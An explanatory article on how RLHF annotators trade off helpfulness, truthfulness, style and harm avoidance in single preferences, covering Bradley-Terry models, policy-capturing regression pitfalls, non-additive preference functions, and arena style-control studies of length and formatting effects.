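# How annotators weigh competing criteria when giving a single preference

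## What is an annotator deciding when one choice must cover everything?

Companies that build AI chat assistants train them partly on human judgments. An annotator, who may be a paid rater, an expert or a volunteer, reads a prompt and two responses written by a language model, then marks the one that is better overall. This verdict is a single preference, with no breakdown of the reasons. Developers collect thousands of these preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any new response. They then adjust the assistant to produce higher-scoring responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

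Two responses usually differ in more than one way. If the more accurate one is also harder to read, an annotator who picks between them is deciding whether the extra accuracy outweighs the lost readability, perhaps without noticing. Researchers try to infer this trade-off from annotators' choices because a reward model trained on those choices learns it too.

### The task and its instructions

The question annotators get can be very short. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". They were told to judge purely on which response they would prefer to receive as a user. Commercial raters may face a different question. In a Guardian report reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a contract worker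 on Google's Gemini described choosing the response that best fitted a set of guidelines, then rating it for violations of them. Apple's leaked "Preference Ranking Guidelines" run to about 170 pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025). Outsiders normally never see such guidelines, as Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training methods, but two projects from 2022 are exceptions.

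One is InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, published excerpts from the contractors' guidance, which defines three criteria:

- Helpfulness: the response follows the user's intention and helps with the task.
- Truthfulness: the information is accurate and does not mislead.
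- Harmlessness, or harm avoidance: the response causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions.

Style, meaning length, layout, tone and wording, has no separate heading there. Clear language and not rambling both count as helpfulness. But style deserves to be treated as a fourth criterion, since a response can be well written and wrong. The other criteria also overlap. OpenAI listed bad real-world advice as a kind of harm, so a wrong answer about medicines fails on both truthfulness and harm avoidance.

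When criteria conflict, the guidance ranks truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. Contractors should prefer the more helpful response only if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and falls outside "high stakes" domains such as medical advice. This rule is fairly specific, but contractors must still decide what counts as "slightly" and "much", and they are asked to use their best judgment. The rule also applied only to the final evaluations. When contractors labeled the reward model's training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness first.

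Anthropic gave annotators more discretion when it collected HH-RLHF, its "helpful and harmless" dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Anthropic mostly let them interpret these words as they saw fit. In a longer page of advice, it asked them to check specific factual claims, to value empathy in personal matters and concision in practical ones, and to expect politeness, but it didn't rank these criteria. So even though Anthropic separated helpfulness from harm, crowdworkers on the helpfulness task still had to weigh honesty, tone and length against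 each other.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges. Longer guidelines can narrow it but probably cannot remove it. The reason, given in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), is that a principle such as "avoid harm" does not specify in advance how much of another good to give up for it in a borderline case, so somebody has to interpret it each time.

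### From verdicts to scores

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Response A describes the interaction correctly and advises calling the pharmacist, but it is one dense paragraph and doesn't cover timing. Response B is friendly, well laid out and includes a daily schedule, but it misstates the interaction. The table shows each response's score out of ten on the four criteria, followed by the weight two imaginary annotators give each criterion.

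| | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Style | Harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 6 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Response B | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Accuracy-first annotator's weights | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Style-first annotator's weights | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A response's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the annotator's weight for that criterion. For the accuracy-first annotator, A totals 7.9 and B 6.4, so A leads by 1.5. For the style-first annotator, A totals 5.6 and B 8.1, so B leads by 2.5. The annotators agree on every score in the table but prefer different responses because they weight the criteria differently.

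Real annotators do not apply a rule this mechanically, and they do not always repeat themselves. When ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. For pairs they had first called "slightly better" the figure was 59%, not far above a coin toss. The standard formula therefore predicts a probability. It is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

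P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the overall scores of the two responses, and σ, the logistic function, turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. With r written as a weighted sum,

r = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × truthfulness + w₃ × style + w₄ × harm avoidance,

the accuracy-first annotator picks A with probability 0.82 and the style-first annotator picks A with probability 0.08. Only differences count in this formula, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Multiplying all the weights by two does matter: it leaves each annotator's favourite where it was but lifts 0.82 to 0.95. The overall size of the weights thus measures how consistently someone chooses, and only the ratios between them measure what that person cares about.

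The formula assumes that each response has one fixed quality that a single number can represent. Lambert objects that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular on complex material, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The weighted sum also assumes that a good layout can always make up for some amount of error, though some other rules for combining criteria do not. Both the formula and the weighted sum are still useful for seeing what the label leaves out.

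The dataset records only "A" or "B", which leaves out nearly everything in the table. Some projects collect more and then discard it. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers express how strong their preference was, then dropped the weakest cases and treated the rest as equal. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, but each pair still enters training as a winner and a loser.

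A reward model trained on these pairs is a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. During training it scores both responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability for the choice the annotator made. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scores A at 1 and B at 2 but the annotator chose A, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is about 1.3. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise A's score relative to B's, and moves on to the next pair. None of these steps refers to truthfulness or style. If half the annotators were accuracy-first and half style-first, A would win about 45% of the time, and the best-fitting scores would put B ahead by roughly 0.2, a near tie that matches neither group's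 preferences.

### Why conflict pairs matter

Go back to the medicines and subtract B's scores from A's. A is 2 points worse on helpfulness, 4 better on truthfulness, 5 worse on style and 2 better on harm avoidance. This makes it a conflict pair: each response is better on at least one criterion. A comes out ahead whenever

4w₂ + 2w₄ > 2w₁ + 5w₃.

A vote for A is weak evidence that the annotator's weights give A the higher score, because countless sets of weights satisfy the inequality and chance also affects the vote. The accuracy-first annotator would vote for B 18% of the time, and the style-first annotator is about five times as likely to do so. With equal weights, B leads by a quarter of a point, so the pair is close to a toss-up. Narrowing down the weights takes many conflict pairs with different mixtures of advantages, and usually a regression.

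If we replace B with a response C that scores 5, 6, 3 and 8, A is better on every criterion. Anyone who gives all four criteria positive weight should then choose A, whatever the ratios between the weights, so we learn almost nothing about those ratios from that choice. We could learn a little from a very large number of such pairs, because the accuracy-first annotator would choose C by mistake less often, picking A 88% of the time compared with 77% for the style-first annotator. In practice, it is hard to tell that difference from ordinary carelessness.

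Buyl and colleagues measured this by having the language model GPT-4o judge which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles. They then sorted the pairs into three kinds. In a consensus, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. In a conflict, two principles favour different responses. In an indifference, no principle favours either response. An annotator's ranking of two principles can be measured only in pairs where the two conflict, as the share of those pairs in which the annotator sides with one of them. Human annotators went against the consensus in 28.9% of consensus pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and in 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. The paper calls these choices arbitrary. Some surely are, but GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, and annotators may have cared about something outside the 21 principles.

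Annotators choose based on the scores they perceive, which matters a good deal for truthfulness because they can miss errors. If the accuracy-first annotator misses B's error and gives it 9 for truthfulness, B's total rises to 8.4, and B becomes the likelier choice, with probability 0.62. The label then matches the style-first annotator's, even though the two weigh the criteria very differently. Missed errors are common enough to worry about. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and Bai and colleagues report that the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build a large preference dataset, human annotators without AI tools did worse than people and language models working together, especially on tasks with objective answers. The team also repeatedly found pairs too ambiguous or context-dependent for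 trained annotators to confidently name a winner.

### When is a weight a mistake?

The intended, stated and implicit weights on criteria can differ within one project. Intended weights are the ones developers want the labels to reflect. Stated weights are the ones a guideline gives or an annotator reports. Implicit weights are the ones that best account for the choices people make. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, yet their stated order for training labels put helpfulness first, because the alternative required design decisions that they left for later. Anthropic's stated rule was to reward only honest answers, but the dead links suggest that either the implicit weight on honesty was lower or crowdworkers never clicked them.

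Whether such a gap is an error by the annotator depends on what the annotator's job is. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible jobs. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time for. Under the evidence model, they supply independent information, either about facts (such as whether a dose is correct) or about what a community believes and prefers. Under the authority model, they represent the public, somewhat like a small legislature, and their decisions therefore bind the designers.

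Whether the style-first annotator's weight of 0.5 on style is a mistake depends on the annotator's role. Under extension, it is a mistake if the designers would have put truthfulness first, and they may overrule it. Under evidence about facts, it is a mistake whatever the designers think, because it makes the verdict depend less on whether the medicines interact. Under evidence about people's preferences, the weight is a finding, and deleting it would falsify the survey. Under authority, there is no outside standard for it to violate, provided the annotators are representative. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences in how annotators weigh accuracy, concision, empathy and tone express a real plurality of values and are not annotation errors. That holds for preference surveys and authority, but not for extension, where disagreement with the designers is what counts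 as error.

Both 2022 projects combine elements of more than one model of annotation. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and HH-RLHF as evidence. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences and screened applicants for agreement with them, while Anthropic picked crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. But OpenAI also tested whether applicants could spot speech that various groups would find sensitive, which looks like a search for independent evidence, and Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which let its own views influence their judgments. An annotator in such a project may reasonably not know whether to report the company's view, the public's or their own. Coyne suspects that this confusion explains part of the low agreement between annotators.

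In the medicines question, Coyne would treat the correctness of a dose as a matter for evidence about facts, and tone mostly as a matter for extension, since the designers are entitled to decide how their product should sound. A single preference between A and B combines the two judgments, so no single standard can determine whether it is right. Coyne proposes collecting judgments on separable criteria through separate processes, each with its own annotators and instructions, but concedes that someone must still decide how much each criterion counts when they conflict. That decision can in turn be a matter for the designers, for evidence or for the public.

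## How can the weights behind a choice be estimated?

Before anyone can say whether annotators weigh criteria properly, somebody has to find out what weights they use. Researchers usually do this by running a logistic regression on a large number of choices, in five steps:

1. Score both responses in every pair on each criterion. A program can count words or headings. Accuracy needs a human or an LLM grader, which is a language model that scores responses on a criterion.
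2. Subtract B's score from A's.
3. Divide each difference by its standard deviation across the dataset, so that one unit is a typical gap on that criterion.
4. Find the weights that make the observed choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula, now written as P(A preferred) = σ(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …). Each z is a standardised difference, and b absorbs any general lean towards whichever response appears as A.
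5. Read off the coefficients w₁, w₂ and so on. These are the estimated implicit weights.

Suppose clarity has a coefficient of 0.4. Two responses that match on every criterion have an even chance of being preferred. If one is a standard deviation clearer and they still match on everything else, its chance rises to σ(0.4) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) = 0.599, or about 60%. This difference in clarity always multiplies the odds by 1.49, but it adds fewer percentage points when one response is already strongly favored. For example, a response that would already be preferred 80% of the time rises only to 86%.

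*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses this method to compare responses written with and without access to the user's stored memories. A language model proposed features that might explain the choices, and the researchers fitted twelve of them to 291 pairs with a clear preference. The largest coefficients were 0.65 for having more headings, 0.57 for being longer, and 0.39 for how relevant the memories were to the question.

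*DSArena* (2026), which compares AI agents on data-analysis tasks, adds two refinements to its regressions on 2,038 comparisons. It takes logarithms of counts before subtracting, so that going from one chart to two matters more than going from ten to eleven. It also includes a term for the agent behind each analysis, so that a feature's estimated weight doesn't include the general strength of the agents that use it. Arenas, the public websites where users vote between two anonymous responses, rank models with a similar regression called style control. Some analysts let the coefficients differ from voter to voter.

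### Policy capturing

Psychologists have fitted equations to people's judgments for decades. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, who suggested in 1923 that linear models could show "what is on the corn judge's mind". *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) dates the modern method, known as policy capturing or judgment analysis, to a 1955 article by Kenneth Hammond.

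Hammond built on Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people cannot directly observe what they are judging and must infer it from several fallible cues, as a clinician infers an illness from test scores. In policy capturing, a judge rates many cases described by the same cues, and a regression then predicts the ratings from the cues. The predictable part of the ratings is the judge's policy, and the remainder is inconsistency. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) claims only that such an equation can reproduce judgments, since it need not resemble the judge's actual thinking.

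Weights can be estimated by asking people to state them or by fitting a regression to their decisions. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 42 university teachers assigned salaries to profiles of colleagues, and 40 of them also stated how much each factor should count. For all 40, the regression weights predicted new salary decisions better than the stated weights did. In *Comparing the Efficacy of Policy-Capturing Weights and Direct Estimates*, a study of job choice, stated weights predicted better if the researchers assumed that a strength on one attribute could make up for a weakness on another, but regression weights predicted better if they assumed it could not.

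Dawes's main finding suggests that good predictions are not enough reason to trust a model's weights. In one of his examples, psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures, and their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades on average. Linear models of the same students' judgments reached 0.50, but models with random weights, constrained only to have the right sign, reached 0.51, and equal weights reached 0.60. Dawes uses the term "flat maximum" for the fact that very different weights can give nearly the same output. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80.

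Dawes adds that this holds as long as the criteria are not negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the two sums correlate at 0.93 and are hard to tell apart. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, as they might in a dataset of AI responses with many conflict pairs, the two sums correlate at only 0.50, so the maximum is less flat.

### How the coefficients mislead

Accurate responses are often long because they explain more, and long responses tend to have more headings. When criteria occur together like this, the choices contain little information about which one the annotator responded to. If differences on two criteria correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is 2.3 times what it would be without the correlation, and researchers need about five times as many comparisons to get the same precision.

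The coefficients can also be misleading. Hoffman discusses a cue that correlates 0.4 with the judgments and a second cue that does not correlate with them at all, but correlates 0.71 with the first. Regression gives the first cue a weight of 0.80 and the second −0.57. If we call the cues accuracy and length, the negative weight could mean that the annotator penalises length, but Hoffman points out that the numbers would be the same if the judge had never seen the second cue. His remedy is to multiply each coefficient by that cue's own correlation with the judgments, then divide by the share of variance the regression explains. The relative weights become 1 and 0. However, length would also get a zero if the annotator really did reward accuracy and penalise length in proportion to the regression weights.

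An early study of AI summaries shows that criteria can get credit for choices they didn't affect when a study doesn't try to separate them. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to help label summaries with factors such as fluency or invented facts. Whenever one summary won, the study counted every factor unique to it as beating every factor unique to the loser. If one summary had three unique factors and the other had four, a single preference counted as twelve wins, even though one factor may have decided it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is "quite strong". The 2026 studies described above fit all the features jointly instead.

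Joint fitting helps only with criteria that researchers have measured. If an annotator gives coverage a weight of 0.6 and ignores length, but the two correlate at 0.7, a regression on length alone gives it a coefficient of about 0.4. Length then appears to raise the win rate from 50% to 60%, even though the annotator gives it no weight. *DSArena* reports regressions on each feature alone and on all nine together, which helps detect this problem. If a feature's coefficient shrinks sharply in the joint regression, the feature was probably standing in for another of the nine, but a feature whose coefficient holds up could still be standing in for one that wasn't measured.

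Omitting a criterion shrinks every coefficient, even if that criterion is unrelated to the ones measured, because its effect looks like randomness in the annotator's choices. For example, leaving out an independent criterion with a weight of 1.5 lowers a coefficient of 0.4 to about 0.3. The ratios between coefficients stay roughly the same.

A different problem is that a criterion can look unimportant because it hardly varies in the dataset. Suppose each extra point of accuracy adds 0.5 to an annotator's log-odds of choosing a response, and each extra point of style adds 0.2. If differences on both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standardised coefficients are 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for style. If the responses instead come from two strong models that are nearly always right, the standard deviation for accuracy might fall to 0.2 points. Its coefficient would then fall to 0.1 while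 style's stayed at 0.4. Accuracy would seem to matter a quarter as much as style, even though the annotator's preferences hadn't changed.

*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw weight, here 0.5 per point, because it should not depend on how the cues vary together. Using the raw weight would avoid the distortion in this example, but only with enough data. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error on the raw accuracy weight is about ±0.1 in the first dataset and ±0.6 in the second. Raw weights also cannot be compared across criteria in different units, such as points of accuracy and number of headings, which is why researchers standardise them.

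Noise in the scores shrinks coefficients as well. If half the variance in an LLM grader's measured differences in accuracy is random error, a true coefficient of 0.4 is estimated as 0.28, and the apparent win rate falls from 60% to 57%. A grader can be this noisy on differences while appearing fairly accurate on single responses. Subtracting the scores cancels the quality that two responses to the same prompt share, but the variances of the two grading errors add. If the true scores of paired responses correlate at 0.5 and two-thirds of the variance in a grader's single scores is signal, only half the variance in the differences is signal.

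Word counts have no such error, which biases the comparison in favor of length. If the same noisy grader scores accuracy, and length correlates 0.5 with accuracy, the regression for an annotator who cares only about accuracy gives accuracy a coefficient of 0.24 and length 0.11. The two largest coefficients in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are for headings and length, which a program can count. These effects may well be real, but some of their lead over the graded features could come from better measurement.

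Researchers can reduce the noise by grading more carefully. The method in *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a language model compare options in pairs, about 30 times per option on each dimension. It shows each pair in both orders, discards verdicts that change with the order, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the rest to get scores. The paper treats direct scoring from 0 to 5 as faster but more prone to drift. But repeated comparison cannot remove a consistent bias in the grader. If the grader wrongly scores longer options as more accurate, the accuracy coefficient will include part of the annotator's preference for length.

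### The limit set by inconsistency

A regression cannot predict choices that annotators would not repeat. A model's accuracy could still exceed the 68% agreement in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest (51 of 75 pairs), because the retest compares two noisy verdicts, whereas a test of a model compares one noisy verdict with a fixed prediction.

Suppose an annotator picks their usual favourite in each pair with probability p, independently each time, and ties are ignored. Two sessions then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. A model that always predicted the favourite would be right 80% of the time. If the annotator instead always chose the same way on some pairs and at random on the rest, the same 68% agreement would imply a best possible accuracy of 68%. The best possible accuracy therefore lies between 68% and 80%, and the retest figure could easily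 be ten points off because there were so few comparisons.

Participants repeated 34 of 46 choices (73.9%) when their preference was strong, and the paper describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on such pairs as approaching that level. By the same arithmetic, the ceiling on accuracy is between 74% and 85%. The model may still leave a good deal unexplained, including the influence of criteria nobody has thought to measure.

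Inconsistency also makes annotators harder to compare. In the lens model, the correlation between two people's judgments is roughly G × R₁ × R₂, where G is the similarity of their policies and each R is how consistently one person applies their own. Doherty and colleagues report that 16 insurance managers judging job candidates had consistencies between 0.45 and 0.70. Even if the least and most consistent managers had identical policies, their judgments would correlate at only about 0.3. Low agreement among annotators is weak evidence that they weigh criteria differently, unless researchers also know how often each annotator disagrees with themselves.

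### Do criteria add up?

The regression assumes that an extra point of style counts the same whether the response is right or wrong. That seems doubtful, but departures from it are surprisingly hard to detect. When higher scores always push a judgment in the same direction, a weighted sum can fit well even if the real rule is quite different. In one experiment that Dawes cites, the researchers assigned values to ellipses by multiplying their size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three, with equal weights, still correlated 0.97 with those values. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* attributes earlier failures to find non-additive judgment to a lack of good alternative models. It reanalyses clinicians' diagnoses and gets a better fit from models that account for how scattered a patient's scores are.

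Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, make a much weaker assumption. They study people who score an item on several criteria and then rate it overall, and they call the mapping from scores to overall rating a preference function. They require only that this function is non-decreasing, meaning that an item that scores at least as high as another on every criterion should not get a lower overall rating. This allows for thresholds, diminishing returns and interactions between criteria.

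Kitch and Shah then prove that standard models cannot learn some non-decreasing functions, however much data they are trained on. This applies to weighted sums and to models that transform each criterion or multiply criteria together. They describe the resulting error as equal to random guessing "up to constant factors", but the constant in their proof is about 1/18,000, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. The proof therefore shows that the error never vanishes, but not that it is large in practice. A second result shows that additive models can put a fixed share of all pairs of items in the wrong order.

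Their third result bears most directly on implicit weights, because it shows that a linear model can rank the criteria themselves wrongly. A small case makes the reason visible. Imagine a rater who approves a response only if it is both accurate and clear, and who sees this sample:

| Response | Number seen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate but unclear | 40 | 0 |
| Clear but inaccurate | 10 | 0 |
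| Accurate and clear | 10 | 1 |

The rater treats the two criteria identically, but the best-fitting weighted sum without an intercept gives accuracy a weight of 0.11 and clarity 0.44, because the sample contains more accurate but unclear responses than clear but inaccurate ones. If the rater instead favors accuracy slightly, scoring accurate but unclear responses 0.1 rather than 0, the weights become 0.20 and 0.40, so clarity still wrongly gets the larger weight. Kitch and Shah note that a published comparison of how experts weigh novelty against feasibility could have made this error, though they don't show that it did.

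Their own method fits a non-decreasing function but penalises deviations from a weighted sum. It tries many penalty strengths and keeps the one that best predicts ratings left out of the fitting. If the true relationship is linear, the method loses little accuracy. In simulations where the overall score was the lowest of the weighted criterion scores, linear regression had about 1.2 times the error of the new method with 50 samples and over 13 times with 1,000.

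On Tripadvisor, users rate hotels from one to five stars overall and for service, rooms, location, cleanliness, value and sleep quality. On about 332,000 reviews from 2019, the flexible method cut prediction error by only 12% compared with linear regression. Most of the error was noise that no function of the six scores could explain, but the flexible method removed 69% of the rest. A weighted sum therefore predicts the overall rating adequately but is a poor description of what guests value. One bad aspect can spoil a stay, while excellence in others adds little. With the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two improved the overall rating a lot, but raising it from four to five did almost nothing.

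Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews of submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Each review scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. Contribution accounted for 47% of the three scores' power to predict the overall rating. An extra point on one criterion raised the rating by about 0.4 if the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 if they were at 3 or 4. The model predicted ratings worst when its penalty was set to force a pure weighted sum of the criteria.

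Kitch and Shah also asked how much depends on each reviewer's own way of combining criterion scores. They replaced every overall rating with the one the shared preference function implies from that reviewer's criterion scores, then accepted the papers with the highest averages, keeping the real acceptance rate of 29%. Nearly 16% of decisions changed. They caution that area chairs, who make the real decisions, don't apply a strict cut-off, and that a reviewer may have good reasons outside the three criteria. Rounding also contributes, since reviewers could give only even numbers while the implied ratings could take any value. Many decisions are also fragile. Among submissions that were accepted or rejected, about 30% of outcomes would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved a single step on the scale. The 16% is best read as a rough measure of how much the combining rule matters when many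 papers are close to the line.

Neither dataset contains choices between AI responses, and the curves have different shapes in the two datasets, so they don't provide a replacement for the weighted sum. They are still a reason to test the weighted sum each time it is used.

Two departures from it seem especially plausible for annotators. One is a threshold, where an annotator might reject any response that scores below 6 for truthfulness and choose on style among the rest. Response B in the medicines example, with 5 for truthfulness, would lose to A. With a 6, it would win on layout, and any further gain in truthfulness would make no difference. A single weight for truthfulness would average over these cases without describing any of them correctly. Kitch and Shah cite interviews about a moral choice, who should get a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other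 non-linear rules.

In lexicographic choice, which works like alphabetical order, the annotator compares the responses on the most important criterion and looks at the next one only if they tie. With scores from 1 to 10, a weighted sum can imitate this if accuracy weighs more than nine times as much as style, because one point of accuracy then outweighs even a nine-point gap in style. But if 80% of the pairs in a dataset tie on accuracy, style decides 80% of the verdicts. A reader of those results could easily conclude that the annotator cares most about style, even though the annotator would never choose a less accurate response for its style.

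### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can find out whether length matters in itself or only accompanies something else by controlling what varies, but not by collecting more data of the same kind. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) set every attribute of its candidate profiles at random and had the language model Gemini 2.0 score them. Randomisation removes the correlation between attributes, so each regression coefficient is an average causal effect, even if the judge doesn't combine the attributes by adding them up. The paper proposes the same design for human recruiters.

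A response's accuracy is harder to randomize than a line on a CV, so researchers change a single feature of a response and ask annotators to choose between the original and the edited version. If a version cut by a third, with every fact kept, wins 50% of the time, length had no effect in those pairs. That result would solve Hoffman's puzzle about accuracy and length for that cut. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses minimal pairs of this kind to check its regression coefficients, because a regression can attribute one feature's effect to another when the two are correlated. The paper studies language models, but the same reasoning applies to people.

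Editing a response to estimate the weight of one criterion works only if the edit leaves the other criteria unchanged. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instructs a language model to improve one attribute of a response while "strictly preserving" all the others, but the model may fail to do this, and sometimes it is impossible. Adding a missing warning, for example, also makes the response longer. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), people checked machine-made edits to scientific papers and judged 88% of the changes to the papers' underlying logic correct. An experiment on annotators would need a similar check, since failed edits would make the results harder to interpret.

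The size of the effect also depends on the size of the edit, so deleting one heading can give a different result from deleting all of them. Neither test shows how often headings decide ordinary choices. Researchers still need a sample of real pairs to estimate that.

Researchers can, however, edit responses to measure a trade-off directly and test whether criteria add up. Take four versions of the answer about medicines: correct or incorrect, and plain or well laid out. Suppose the correct version beats the incorrect one 75% of the time when the layout is the same (odds of 3 to 1), and the well-laid-out version beats the plain one 60% of the time when the content is the same (1.5 to 1). If the criteria add up, the correct but plain version should beat the incorrect but well-laid-out one at odds of 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 to 1, or 67% of the time. With several hundred votes, researchers could distinguish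 this from a win rate of 75%, which would mean that annotators ignore layout when the responses differ in accuracy.

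## Do length and formatting decide the choice?

Arena operators have collected hundreds of thousands of votes, and have mostly studied length and formatting by fitting regressions to those votes rather than by editing responses. The coefficients therefore show which responses tend to win, but are only weak evidence of why.

In August 2024 Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, ranked the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though many users thought Claude was better. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, suspected that voters were partly rewarding presentation. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to measure how much presentation affected the votes.

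### How style control works

An arena's ordinary ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry regression that gives each model a single strength, β. Style control adds four terms for differences between the two answers:

P(A preferred) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z's are standardised differences between the two answers in length, headers, lists and bold text. Length is the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The regression estimates the β's and γ's together, and the arena then ranks models by β alone. This ranking estimates how the models would fare if the two answers in every comparison had the same length and formatting.

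Before standardising each difference, LMSYS divided it by the sum of the two values. A 20-token gap therefore becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, which means that if two models are equally strong and their answers have the same formatting, the answer that is a standard deviation longer should win about 56% of the time. Lists, headers and bold text had coefficients of 0.031 or less, so each should change the win rate by less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Adjusting for both length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

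The arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, made the style-controlled ranking its default view in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But in August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the ranking of models with web search would go back to the ordinary regression, because style had different effects there.

### The French votes

The French government opened the Compar:IA arena to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its French-language votes, excluding ties, and ranked 116 models. In about 11% of these battles the conversation continued after the vote, so the researchers reconstructed each answer as it stood when the user voted and measured only that text.

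They first fitted a regression with five kinds of formatting, then a joint regression that added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Both also account for each model's strength. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when a response is one standard deviation ahead on a feature. The last column converts the joint figure into a win rate between two otherwise equal responses. For bold text, an 11% rise takes even odds to 1.11 to 1, which is a win rate of 1.11 ÷ 2.11, or 52.6%.

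| Feature | Odds, formatting only | Odds, joint regression | Win rate, joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | not included | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | not included | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% | 50.4% |

These effects are small. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with an extra standard deviation of bold text would win about 53 of 100 votes instead of 50. The joint figure for lists and the formatting-only figure for code blocks are too close to zero to count as effects.

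The estimated effect of bold text falls by nearly half in the joint regression because long answers tend to contain more bold text. The joint regression uses fewer battles (127,092) because some answers lacked a measurement, but this explains none of the drop, since the formatting-only figure for bold was +20.4% on those same battles.

The figure for length is probably too low. One of the added language features is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. In the joint regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio lowers the odds of winning by 26.3%, and some of that must be the effect of length. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that length, formatting and this ratio overlap too much for their separate coefficients to have a simple meaning.

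Vocabulary variety is easier to interpret. It had the largest positive effect in the study, and voters have to read an answer to notice it. The researchers measured it as the type-token ratio within a moving window of 50 words, which makes it almost unrelated to the length of the whole answer. The effect remained between 11.7% and 16.8% when they used another formula or excluded either grammatical words or capitalised ones. Varied vocabulary could mean less repetition or more technical terms, and the data do not show which of these voters liked.

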